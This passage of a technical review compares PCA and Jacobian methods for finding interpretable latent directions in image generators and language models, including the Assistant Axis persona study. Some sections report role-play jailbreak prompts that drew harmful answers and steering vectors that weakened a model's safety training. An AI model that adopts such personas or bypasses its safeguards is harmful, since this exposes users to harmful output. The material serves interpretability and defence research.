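$$\text{Cov}(h) = \text{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{role}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(h \mid \text{role})\big].$$

PCA on the role vectors uses only the differences between roles. The model answers the same questions in every role, so most of the variation due to topic and wording averages out. That variation is large in ordinary chats, where the persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance across 18,777 answers, depending on the model.

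It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Because the components are ordered by how much variance they explain, the first must explain at least 17.5% in Gemma but could explain as little as 3.7% in Llama.

### What the components look like

To interpret a component, Lu and colleagues looked at the role vectors closest to its direction and those closest to the opposite direction. The table lists three roles from each end.

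| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, trickster, bard / engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, wanderer, trickster / evaluator, examiner, reviewer | ghost, hermit, wraith / interpreter, tutor, evaluator |
| Second | chef, bartender, playwright / synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | swarm, hive, egregore / procrastinator, amateur, teenager | avatar, egregore, swarm / teenager, amateur, fool |
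| Third | archaeologist, collector, composer / teacher, tutor, instructor | caregiver, counselor, empath / hacker, spy, saboteur | idealist, survivor, blogger / robot, mathematician, virus |

The first component has fantastical or bohemian characters at one end and careful professionals at the other. It orders the roles similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues guessed that it measures closeness to the Assistant.

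They could check this guess because the Assistant's vector was not among those given to PCA. They computed it from answers to the same questions, with neutral instructions or none. On the first component, it was 3% of the way from one end of the range that the roles covered. On each of the next nine components, it was between 27% and 50% of the way from the nearer end. The vector's position is better evidence than a list of role names, since a reader can find a theme in almost any list.

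The later components are harder to name. The second seems to run from collective beings, such as an egregore (a mind formed by a group), to individuals in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma. For the third, Lu and colleagues put question marks after their labels, such as "empathetic" to "blunt" for Qwen. They did not test these labels by changing the models' activations.

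The Gemma results also contain a mix-up. The roles that the main text lists for the chat model are the ones an appendix lists for the base model, and the appendix gives different roles for the chat model. The first component looks similar in both of the chat model's lists, but in the appendix's list the third has "philosopher", "simulacrum" and "virus" at one end, which doesn't fit the label "solitary" very well.

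### Defining the axis by contrast

For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues did not use the first component. They defined the *Assistant Axis* as

$$a = d - m,$$

where $d$ is the average activation of the default Assistant and $m$ is the average of the "fully" role-playing vectors. This is a difference between two labelled groups, like the directions that Haas and colleagues computed from faces with and without glasses.

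The first component is the direction in which the roles vary most, while the axis runs from the roles' mean to the Assistant, so the two directions can differ. Suppose the roles have mean $(0,0)$ and uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and the Assistant is at $(0,5)$. The first component is then $(1,0)$, and the axis points along $(0,1)$, at right angles to it.

In the three chat models, the first component and the contrast were fairly close, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, or an angle of less than about 45°. But in Llama 3.1 70B, the Assistant did not lie at one end of the first component, so Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast for repeating the work on other models. In the January abstract of *The Assistant Axis*, they called the axis the leading component of persona space, but in the ICML abstract they describe it only as an axis in activation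 space.

The PCA results suggested that closeness to the Assistant was worth measuring, but researchers can now compute that axis without PCA.

### Steering and capping

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations at every token, much as an image edit adds a direction to a latent code. Lu and colleagues gave the models 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, the models usually still identified as an AI. When steered away from the Assistant, they more often answered as the character. Qwen, playing a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma took on nonhuman characters more often than human ones, and Llama took on both about equally often. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, particularly in Gemma and Llama.

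Some prompts try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a character who would go along with harmful requests. These prompts drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Steering along the axis towards the Assistant lowered the rate significantly, mostly by leading the models to engage with the question but give a harmless answer. Steering with the first component had similar effects.

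Constant steering also changes answers that were fine to begin with. *Activation capping* changes an activation only when it falls too far from the Assistant. With $v$ as the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ as the lowest value allowed, it replaces

$$h \quad\text{by}\quad h - v\,\min\big(v^T h - \tau,\; 0\big).$$

If $\tau = 5$ and the activation's coordinate along the axis is 3, capping adds $2v$. If the coordinate is 7, it adds nothing.

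Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the coordinates in their collection of 912,000 answers, which was roughly the Assistant's average. Capping eight layers of Qwen or sixteen of Llama cut harmful answers to the role-based prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They tried many combinations of layers and thresholds on these tests and reported the best, so the result on new tests might be a little worse. Capping along the first component reduced harmful answers less.

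The axis can also track how far a model drifts from the Assistant during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant when helping with code, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. The researchers also gave Qwen a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The further its first answer was from the Assistant, the more often its second was harmful, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52). But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers, so the distance gives little information about which character the model has moved to.

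### How the list of roles affects the result

For a GAN, researchers draw codes from the distribution used to train the generator, so the covariance of the activations is a property of the network. Roles have no such natural distribution, so Lu and colleagues chose them with Claude's help and gave each the same number of questions.

If a share $p$ of the roles is nonhuman, and the average nonhuman role lies a distance $D$ from the average human one, the gap between the groups contributes $p(1-p)D^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. This contribution is $0.25D^2$ when half the roles are nonhuman, and about $0.05D^2$ when one in twenty is. Changing the list of roles can therefore move a component from first place to fifth, even if the model stays the same.

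The judge's categories also affect the result. In each model, at least 102 roles contributed both a "fully" and a "somewhat" vector, which differ in whether the model still identifies as an AI. The data therefore already vary in closeness to the Assistant before PCA. But these pairs may not explain the whole first component, because Lu and colleagues found a related component using 240 character traits without such pairs. That component ran from traits like "conscientious" and "calm" to traits like "flippant" and "bitter".

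PCA gave a different result on another list of traits. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports PCA on 385 trait vectors from a language model. The first component, with 37% of the variance, concerned intellectual competence, and the second, with 22%, concerned warmth. Psychologists had found a similar pair of dimensions in people's judgements of trait words in 1968. The difference may also be partly due to the study's model and its method of computing the vectors.

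The size of the list seems to matter less. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, drew 30 roles and 50 questions at random from the original lists, and their axis for Qwen had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. But a random sample keeps the balance of the original list, so this does not show what a differently balanced list would give. Demir, in *Persona Explorer*, a five-week student project, represented personas by sparse autoencoder features and again found Assistant-like roles at one end of the first component.

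The language of the prompts matters more. When Yoo and colleagues translated the roles and questions into 30 other languages, the similarity of the resulting axes to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, so noise can't explain the Swahili result. In all 30 languages, the default Assistant fell below the English capping threshold, so capping would change even its ordinary answers. The threshold was close to the English Assistant's average, which makes this less surprising. The differences in direction affected steering only modestly. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis did.

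### Searching for sensitive directions

Jacobian methods need neither a list of roles nor a default character. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, look for a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations $h_t$ at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the problem is

$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R} \; \big\| h_t(\theta) - h_t(0) \big\|^2 .$$

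For a very small $R$, the best $\theta$ is $R$ times the first right singular vector of the Jacobian between the two layers. Mack and Turner use a larger $R$ and train $\theta$ by gradient ascent, which can find effects that the derivative at one point misses. Different random starts can give different vectors.

A person then reads the text the model writes with each vector added. Of 32 vectors trained on one harmful request, most only reworded the model's refusal. A few others either weakened its safety training or made it treat the request as part of a fantasy game. In a small base model, a vector trained on a single arithmetic problem made the model work step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. Random vectors of the same length rarely did anything interesting.

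Attempts to use the singular vectors without training have had mixed results. In the comments on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack reported trying the small-$R$ version on one prompt and finding nothing interesting. Two years later, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand used power iteration to find the leading singular vectors for a pair of layers in about 15 passes through the network, which let them search every pair. On Qwen3-14B, these vectors steered the model's next-token preferences about as well as trained vectors, but the trained vectors did modestly better when a language model judged the generated text.

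*Power Steering*, a longer account of the same method, describes a vector that raised a base model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 6% to 90% but lowered accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%. It was the best vector found in a search over 378 pairs of layers, and it seems to have been the second singular vector for its pair, since the numbering starts at zero. The account lists the top singular vector for that pair as "bad". The search tried only one sign of each vector, so it may have missed others that work.

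Singular vectors must be perpendicular, but the features a language model uses may not be. Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, therefore fits a small nonlinear network to the effect of the early layer on the later one. Its directions need not match the singular vectors, and they worked better on new prompts than those from the Jacobian alone. The follow-up also cites a finding that more than 800 different vectors each make a model write code, so a long list of directions may produce far fewer distinct behaviours.

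Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts gives global directions, but they can be as entangled as those in image models. *An Exploration of the J-lens*, an unfinished study of the base model Gemma-4-31B, found that one of the strongest directions at layer 30 combined British spelling with accounts of personal experience, and had business language at the other end. The directions it found also depended on how it measured the size of a change. Some that looked dominant in the final layer's activations had little effect on the next token, because the network scales those coordinates down before predicting it.

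## What the directions capture, and where the two methods disagree

The seven main studies decomposed different matrices in different spaces. Haas and colleagues used both methods, so their study has two rows in the table.

| Study | Space | Matrix decomposed | Global or local | What the leading directions changed | How the directions got their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | Latent code $z$ of a GAN | $J^TJ$ for the image | Local | Head angle, gender or hair, depending on the face | Looking at edited images |
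| Härkönen and colleagues | Code $w$, or first-layer activations | Covariance over a million samples | Global | Gender, head rotation, zoom | A user moved sliders and chose layers |
| Shen and Zhou | Code $z$ or $w$ | $A^TA$ from the weights | Global | Orientation and viewpoint (bottom layers) | Annotators and an image classifier |
| Haas and colleagues, PCA | h-space | Covariance at each denoising step | Global | Gender, pose, age | Looking at edited images |
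| Haas and colleagues, Jacobian | h-space | $J_t^TJ_t$ for the predicted noise | Local, but often transferable | Eyes, mouth, eyebrows | Looking at edited images |
| Park and colleagues | Noisy image $x_t$ | $J^TJ$ for the bottleneck activation | Local | Age, gender or species early on, details later | Looking at edited images, sometimes with a prompt as a guide |
| Skierś and colleagues | Embedding of one word | Covariance of gradients | Global for that word | The named subject more than its background | Looking at edited images |
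| Lu and colleagues | Middle-layer activations of a language model | Covariance of role vectors | Global | Fantastical versus professional characters | Reading the role names, then locating the default Assistant |

### Large changes come first

Pose, viewpoint, gender and age are near the top of most of the image models' lists. Changing any of these attributes changes many values at once, whichever space the researchers chose. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce found the same order in BigGAN with the Jacobian. The leading eigenvectors changed an animal's head direction, distance and size, while later ones changed the background, the shading or a few details of the fur. In three GANs trained on faces, the leading changes were head direction, sex and age. Wang and Ponce suspect that a trained generator performs a kind of nonlinear PCA on its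 training photographs, because these changes probably account for much of the pixel variation between faces.

A few directions have most of the effect. In BigGAN, the 10 largest of the 256 eigenvalues of $J^TJ$ make up 99% of the total, and in a PGGAN trained on faces, the 57 largest of 512 do. Trying random directions would not reveal this, because they all seem about equally strong. The squared rate of change along a random direction is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues, so in 256 dimensions its variance is 129 times smaller than that of the eigenvalues.

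Wang and Ponce showed 185 online participants five images changing along the same direction to test whether people noticed the change. For the ten leading eigenvectors, 93.5% saw a change, compared with 89.8% for random directions perpendicular to the top 15 eigenvectors and 48.5% for the bottom ten, even though the steps along the leading eigenvectors were five to ten times shorter. People also rated the leading changes slightly more consistent across images than the random ones (6.72 against 6.42 on a nine-point scale), but no easier to describe (difficulty ratings of 4.91 and 4.82).

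Small or rare attributes come late in the list or not at all, like the glasses that SeFa missed. PCA and the Jacobian can miss a rare attribute for different reasons. Suppose one output is $z_1$ and the other is $\tanh(10(z_2-2))$, which jumps from −1 (no glasses) to 1 (glasses) as $z_2$ passes 2. Only 2.3% of random codes are past that point, so the glasses output has a variance of about 0.09, and PCA ranks it far below $z_1$, which has a variance of 1. The Jacobian misses the glasses at a typical code such as $(0,0)$ because the derivative of the glasses output is practically zero there. The glasses direction comes first in the Jacobian only when $z_2$ is close to 2, where the derivative reaches 10. About 2% of codes are that close.

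Unaligned photographs can also spread one attribute over several directions, which may be part of why Haas and colleagues got clearer principal components for faces than for churches and bedrooms. If the eyes were equally likely to be in any of ten separate places, opening them would need a different direction for each place, and each direction would have a tenth of the variance.

### A generator that separates the two methods

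For a linear generator with standard Gaussian codes, PCA and the Jacobian agree. A single squared term is enough to separate them:

$$G(z_1, z_2) = (z_1,\; z_2^2).$$

The first output has variance 1, and the second has variance $\mathbb{E}[z_2^4] - \mathbb{E}[z_2^2]^2 = 3 - 1 = 2$. The two are uncorrelated, so PCA ranks the second output first.

To use this component as an edit, one needs a direction in the latent space. GANSpace's regression for BigGAN would look for the vector that best predicts the code from the component's coordinate, $x = z_2^2 - 1$:

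$$d = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\,z]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}[(z_2^2-1)\,z_1] \\ \mathbb{E}[(z_2^2-1)\,z_2] \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The slider for the most important component does nothing. If we estimated the averages from a million samples instead of computing them exactly, $d$ would be about 0.002 long and consist entirely of sampling error. Software that rescaled $d$ to length 1 would return this error as if it were a real direction.

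The Jacobian explains the zero. For standard Gaussian codes, integration by parts turns the regression formula into

$$d_k = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,\mathbb{E}[J]^T p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the component and $\lambda_k$ its variance. The regression therefore uses the Jacobian averaged over all codes. Here $J$ is diagonal with entries 1 and $2z_2$, and the second entry averages to zero because positive and negative values cancel.

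GANSpace avoids this problem in BigGAN by using the first linear layer, where $J$ is constant. Härkönen and colleagues found that this layer gave more useful controls than later ones. They also found that PCA on $w$ worked better in StyleGAN than PCA on later activations followed by a regression back to $w$. They do not explain why, but a regression that misses nonlinear effects would produce this result.

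At a single code, nothing cancels, but the answer depends on the code.

| Code | Effect of a small step in $z_1$, per unit | Effect of a small step in $z_2$, per unit | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,1)$ | 1 | 2 | $z_2$ |
| $(0,\,0.1)$ | 1 | 0.2 | $z_1$ |
| $(0,\,-1)$ | 1 | −2 | $z_2$ |

The Jacobian ranks $z_2$ first wherever $|z_2|$ is above one half, which covers 62% of codes. But a positive step in $z_2$ increases the second output at $z_2=1$ and decreases it at $z_2=-1$. If that output measured how far a head is turned away from the camera, the same edit would turn some heads further away and bring others back. The matrix $J^TJ$ is identical at the two codes, so its eigenvectors do not show which way the output will change. Averaging $J^TJ$ over all codes gives 1 and 4 on the diagonal, which ranks $z_2$ first, but neither a positive nor a negative step in $z_2$ has the same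 effect on every image.

The disagreement disappears when PCA uses only samples near one code. Choi and colleagues prove that if the sampled codes are close enough for the generator to be almost linear, the principal components of the outputs are the left singular vectors of the Jacobian at that code. Suppose the codes in the example come from a Gaussian around $(0, 0.1)$ with standard deviation $c$. The outputs then have variances $c^2$ and $0.04c^2 + 2c^4$. PCA ranks the first output higher, as the Jacobian does, until $c$ reaches about 0.69, and ranks the second higher beyond that.

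### Do local directions agree between samples?

GANSpace and SeFa use one list of directions for all images, which works best if the generator responds similarly at different codes. Wang and Ponce applied the eigenvectors from one code at another and correlated the squared rates of change along them with the second code's own eigenvalues. They measured changes in the image with LPIPS, which compares images by their activations in an image-recognition network. A correlation of 1 would mean that the directions have the same relative importance at both codes.

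| Generator and space | Correlation of logarithms | Correlation of raw values |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| PGGAN faces | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| StyleGAN faces, $z$ | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| StyleGAN faces, $w$ | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| StyleGAN2 faces, $z$ | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| StyleGAN2 faces, $w$ | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| StyleGAN2 cats, $z$ | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| StyleGAN2 cats, $w$ | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Wang and Ponce rely mainly on the correlation of the logarithms, because the eigenvalues span five to ten orders of magnitude. But that correlation can be high largely because of directions that have almost no effect anywhere. The correlation of the raw values gives more weight to the few strongest directions, which a user would try first, and it is lower in all but one row. So the directions that barely matter are much the same from code to code, but the order of the strongest ones varies more.

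Training seems to produce much of the structure that the codes share. In BigGAN, the later layers also strongly amplify the directions that the early layers amplify most. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights within each layer, this alignment disappeared. The alignment helps explain why SeFa can find useful directions from the first weight matrix alone.

Choi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about StyleGAN2. Their local directions in $w$ are the leading left singular vectors of the mapping network's Jacobian. For each number of directions $k$, they measured the distance between the $k$-dimensional subspaces at different codes, using 1,000 samples for each comparison with local directions and 100 for pairs of random subspaces. One of their measures was the same combination of principal angles that Park and colleagues later used for diffusion models. From smallest to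 largest, the distances on this measure were:

1. between local subspaces at two codes only 0.1 apart in $z$
2. between a local subspace and GANSpace's
3. between a local subspace and SeFa's
4. between local subspaces at two random codes
5. between two random subspaces.

On their other measure, which depends only on the largest angle, SeFa's subspace was slightly further from the local subspaces than the local subspaces were from each other.

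The local subspaces have something in common, since they are closer to each other than random subspaces are. But they are much farther apart at random codes than at nearby ones, so the directions change a lot across the latent space. (Two random codes in 512 dimensions are typically about 32 apart, so a distance of 0.1 is tiny.) GANSpace's subspace is a compromise between the local ones. It is closer to a typical local subspace than two local subspaces are to each other, just as an average is closer to most data points than they are to one another.

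The compromise matters most for large edits. Choi and colleagues moved codes up to 12 units in $w$ and measured the FID of 10,000 edited images at each distance. GANSpace and SeFa had a fairly low FID for short moves. Their FID rose sharply for longer moves, where the local directions did much better. Choi and colleagues also compared GANSpace's edits with edits along the closest local directions. In one example, GANSpace's glasses edit also raised the head, while the local direction added only the glasses.

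The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Wang and Ponce measured how the image changes, whereas Choi and colleagues measured only how the mapping network spreads codes out in $w$. On the logarithmic scale, directions in $w$ are more consistent than directions in $z$ for every StyleGAN model in the table, as expected if much of the bending happens in the mapping network. The raw values do not show this difference for the cats, so it may not hold for the strongest directions.

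### Perpendicular directions

PCA and the Jacobian both return perpendicular directions, but the directions for different attributes need not be perpendicular. For example, if the directions for width and height are perpendicular, the direction for size lies between them because it increases both, so no perpendicular set can contain all three.

A method that does not require right angles can test how much this matters. The one that Voynov and Babenko developed learns $K$ directions, the columns of a matrix, together with a second network called the reconstructor:

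1. Draw a random code $z$, one of the directions $a_k$, and a strength $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6.
2. Generate $G(z)$ and $G(z + \varepsilon a_k)$.
3. Have the reconstructor predict $k$ and $\varepsilon$ from the two images.
4. Adjust the directions and the reconstructor to make the predictions more accurate, and repeat.

The generator does not change. The loss is the classification error for $k$ plus 0.25 times the absolute error in $\varepsilon$. Without the second term, the method found some directions that turned every image into the same picture. Such directions make $k$ easy to guess but are useless for editing.

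Directions can be easy to tell apart without being meaningful. For anime faces, a reconstructor identified random directions 85% of the time, yet Voynov and Babenko's human judges found none of them interpretable. In BigGAN, the reconstructor identified the coordinate axes less often than random directions (66% against 76%), although the judges found far more of the axes interpretable.

Voynov and Babenko tried both perpendicular directions and directions of length 1 at any angle to each other. The two versions found similar sets of interpretable directions. Allowing any angle generally gave more of them, but for anime faces and BigGAN, the perpendicular version found more interesting ones. Voynov and Babenko suggest that requiring right angles encourages variety by preventing the method from learning the same direction twice.

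The results were clearer on medical images. Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, chose this method over GANSpace and SeFa because interpretable directions do not have to be perpendicular. They trained a GAN and a VAE, each with 32 latent coordinates, on 246,016 slices from chest scans of 1,010 patients. Every version found the same eight changes: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position, thickness, breast size and position along the body. Requiring the directions to be perpendicular made these changes more entangled and lowered the reconstructor's accuracy. The accuracy fell from 90.6% to 85.6% for the GAN with the simpler reconstructor, but by less than one percentage point for the VAE.

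Schön and colleagues did not run PCA or SeFa on the scans, so the result does not show that those methods would do worse. The first author, who had no formal training in reading medical images, labelled the directions by eye. Because the directions could be at any angle to one another, the team could also learn 100 of them in a 32-dimensional space, which reduced the entanglement further but produced more duplicates.

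Even without the requirement, the learned directions stay close to the leading eigenvectors. Wang and Ponce examined the directions that Voynov and Babenko had labelled in a PGGAN face model. Each was significantly aligned with one to three of the top 60 eigenvectors out of 512. Removing the directions' components outside those 60 made little visible difference to the edits. But three labelled directions were aligned with the same eigenvector and two with another, so the eigenvectors and the labels did not match one to one.

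Learned directions also have the disadvantage of being unranked. When Khrulkov and colleagues compared methods on images with known attributes, the learned directions scored below both PCA and SeFa on all four datasets. The researchers allowed only ten directions per method and note that, unlike PCA, the learned method has no ranking from which to pick the best ten. They also required perpendicular directions throughout, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of relaxing that requirement. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) applies the same approach to diffusion models, generating each pair of images from the same starting noise and shifting the h-space activations for one of them.

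Perpendicular directions in latent space can also change the output in the same way. For example, if the output doesn't depend on $z_2$, equal steps along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have exactly the same effect. The Jacobian's singular vectors avoid this for small steps because the output changes they cause are also perpendicular.

### When two eigenvalues are nearly equal

An eigenvector is only as stable as the gap between its eigenvalue and the next. Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ along two axes, and a small disturbance adds $\delta$ to the two off-diagonal entries. Both eigenvectors turn by an angle $\theta$, where

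$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\delta}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}.$$

If three axes have eigenvalues 5.1, 4.9 and 1, a disturbance of 0.2 between the first two turns them by 32° within their shared plane, which doesn't move. The same disturbance between the second and third tilts the plane by only 3°. The plane is stable, even though the axes within it are not, because its two eigenvalues are far from the third. In the squared example, the two eigenvalues are equal at $z_2 = 1/2$, where $J$ is the identity matrix, so the choice of axes there is arbitrary.

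Wang and Ponce saw this kind of mixing when they compared their eigenvectors with directions that the Hessian penalty had found in BigGAN. For three of these directions, the top ten eigenvectors together accounted for 99.8%, 96.4% and 99.0% of the squared length, while the best single eigenvector accounted for 98.8%, 49.9% and 85.2%. They attribute such splits to close eigenvalues, citing a direction split between two neighbouring eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 8.3 and 7.4, so they do not use the angles between individual eigenvectors to compare codes.

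If an attribute is split across two neighbouring components, it may lie entirely in the plane they span but align with neither, so mixtures of the two are worth trying.

Sampling alone can disturb PCA's components. If two components have variances close to $\lambda$, the error in their estimated covariance is about $\lambda/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ Gaussian samples. With the million samples that GANSpace uses, two components whose variances differ by 10% typically turn by about half a degree. With 400 samples, they turn by about 22°. Lu and colleagues had about 400 role vectors per model, so some of their later persona components could look quite different with another sample of roles.

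## Why naming a direction takes inspection, and how far it can be automated

PCA and Jacobian analysis return only a vector and a number for each component, so even a component that stays the same from sample to sample has no name. A label such as "age" has to come from a person who looks at the outputs or from a model trained on text. The sign of the vector is arbitrary, so that person or model must also check which direction is older.

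A direction's name also has to hold for many outputs. If a direction is called "smile", a moderate step one way should widen the smile on faces nobody has inspected, a step the other way should reduce it, and the rest of the picture should stay roughly the same. A single edited face can't establish this. GANSpace's "wrinkles" edit, for example, worked on adults but did almost nothing to a child. Other names are accurate only for small steps, or leave out a change that the direction also makes to the background.

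### What the images leave open

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee one attribute per direction for arbitrary generative models from the images alone. Such a guarantee would make directions easy to name.

Suppose that images come from two or more independent factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ whose distribution has a density. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$ almost everywhere. For any generator $G$, one can then define another,

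$$G'(z') = G\big(f^{-1}(z')\big),$$

which produces the same images equally often. A method that separates the factors of $G$ must mix those of $G'$, and no number of images will tell it which generator made them.

For Gaussian codes, a rotation is enough to mix two factors without changing the distribution of images. Let $z_1$ set the age of a face and $z_2$ the brightness of the photograph. The new coordinates $z_1' = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2' = (z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A generator controlled by $z'$ makes the same distribution of photographs, but raising $z_1'$ makes the face older and the picture brighter. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as a uniform one.

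*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes, however, that the structure of real data and real networks may favour one solution over the others, so a model may learn the true factors without labels. It is hard to know when this has happened. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

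Some runs separated the factors well, but no score computed without labels reliably identified those runs. Settings chosen on one labelled dataset and applied to another did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in 59.3% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

### Rotations, and the measure of change

PCA and Jacobian analysis have more to go on than a pile of images, because they can run the generator and look inside it. This removes the ambiguity of rotation. If $z' = Rz$ for a rotation $R$, the Jacobian at the matching code becomes $J' = JR^T$, so

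$$J'^TJ' = R\,(J^TJ)\,R^T, \qquad J'(Rv_i) = Jv_i = \sigma_i u_i .$$

Rotating the latent coordinates rotates the Jacobian's right singular vectors but doesn't alter the image changes they produce. The Jacobian therefore gives the same two image changes whichever coordinates training happened to produce for age and brightness, provided their singular values differ.

Besides rotations, the theorem also allows swirls, which turn each code around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. A swirl also preserves a Gaussian distribution, but it shears the latent space locally. In the age-and-glasses example, suppose that the shear at one code changes the Jacobian from $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ to $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$. A unit step along the top direction then raises age by 0.67 and glasses by 2.20, instead of 2.12 each, although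 the code still produces the same face. None of these maps changes the result of PCA on the images, which depends only on which images appear and how often.

Both methods rely on a measure of output change, so the ranking is only as sensible as that measure. In the age-and-glasses example, even doubling the age output turns the leading latent direction from $(0.71, 0.71)$ to about $(0.84, 0.54)$. The table gives the effects of a unit step along each direction, measured in the original output units so that the rows are comparable.

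| Scale of the age output | Leading direction | Change in age, glasses | Second direction | Change in age, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12, 2.12 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71, −0.71 |
| 2 | (0.84, 0.54) | 2.22, 1.93 | (0.54, −0.84) | 0.25, −1.14 |
| 10 | (0.89, 0.45) | 2.24, 1.80 | (0.45, −0.89) | 0.01, −1.33 |

The network is the same in every row, but the second direction depends on the scale. At the original scale, it changes age as much as glasses, so nobody would call it "glasses". At a scale of ten, it changes almost nothing but glasses.

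The Jacobian method can return any perpendicular set of latent directions, in any order, if the measure of output change is chosen to suit. Let a symmetric matrix $M$ define the squared size of an output change as $(Jv)^TM(Jv)$, and suppose that every latent step has some effect on the output, so that some matrix $J^+$ satisfies $J^+J = I$. Let $B$ be a matrix whose eigenvectors are the chosen directions, in order, with decreasing positive eigenvalues. Then $M = (J^+)^TBJ^+$ gives $J^TMJ = B$, so the method returns exactly the chosen list. Most such measures would be absurd, but squared pixel differences are also a choice. Haas and colleagues change the measure when they use masks to restrict it to the eyes or hair, which gives every pixel outside the region a scale of zero.

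### Checking a name by hand

In a good manual check, someone proposes a name after looking at edits of one set of samples, then tests it only on a second set. If the edit works on all 20 held-out faces, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 faces and no failures, the upper limit is about 3%. The test should edit each face with steps of several sizes, both forward and backward along the direction, because a direction that changes only the smile at a small step may make the face look like a different person at a large one.

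The raters should not know what the edit is supposed to do. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, followed this rule in ten experiments on FLUX.1-schnell that strengthened or weakened sparse features similar to those of an SAE. Annotators saw pairs of images from the same random seed, one of them edited, and answered one question by choosing from a fixed list of labels. A list for naming directions should include "no clear change" and "something else changed".

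Five of the experiments had three annotators each, and the agreement between pairs of them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71 to 0.80. Kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two people agree on 85% of the images and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.70. The other five experiments had a single annotator, so nobody knows how much those labels depend on the person.

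The test also needs random directions as controls. Random steps of the same latent length are easy to outperform, so it is fairer to lengthen them until they change the image as much as the direction being tested.

In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) measured how often experts accept random concepts as present in an artwork. They extracted 128 visual concepts from the activations of a model that identifies artistic styles, then showed art historians 50 artworks with three concepts each. The model associated some of these concepts with the artwork, and the others were random. The historians judged that 83% of the associated concepts appeared in the artwork, but they also accepted 30% of the random ones, so the 83% should be compared with a baseline of 30% rather than zero.

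Finally, the record should include the directions that nobody could name. Ten good names out of 12 directions are much better evidence than ten out of 500. Limpijankit and colleagues had three historians rate each of the 128 concepts for coherence, and 35 concepts scored 1 or 2 out of 5. Mazur and colleagues disclose that they inspected roughly 2,000 features. They chose cases that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded.

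### Automatic names, compared with human ones

An attribute classifier can automate much of this repetitive work by scoring images before and after an edit. The attribute that changes most becomes the direction's name, and the other scores measure side effects. But the classifier's list of attributes is fixed, so one trained on faces can't identify a lamp moving in the background. Two attributes can also get the same direction, as "gender" and "glasses" did in SeFa.

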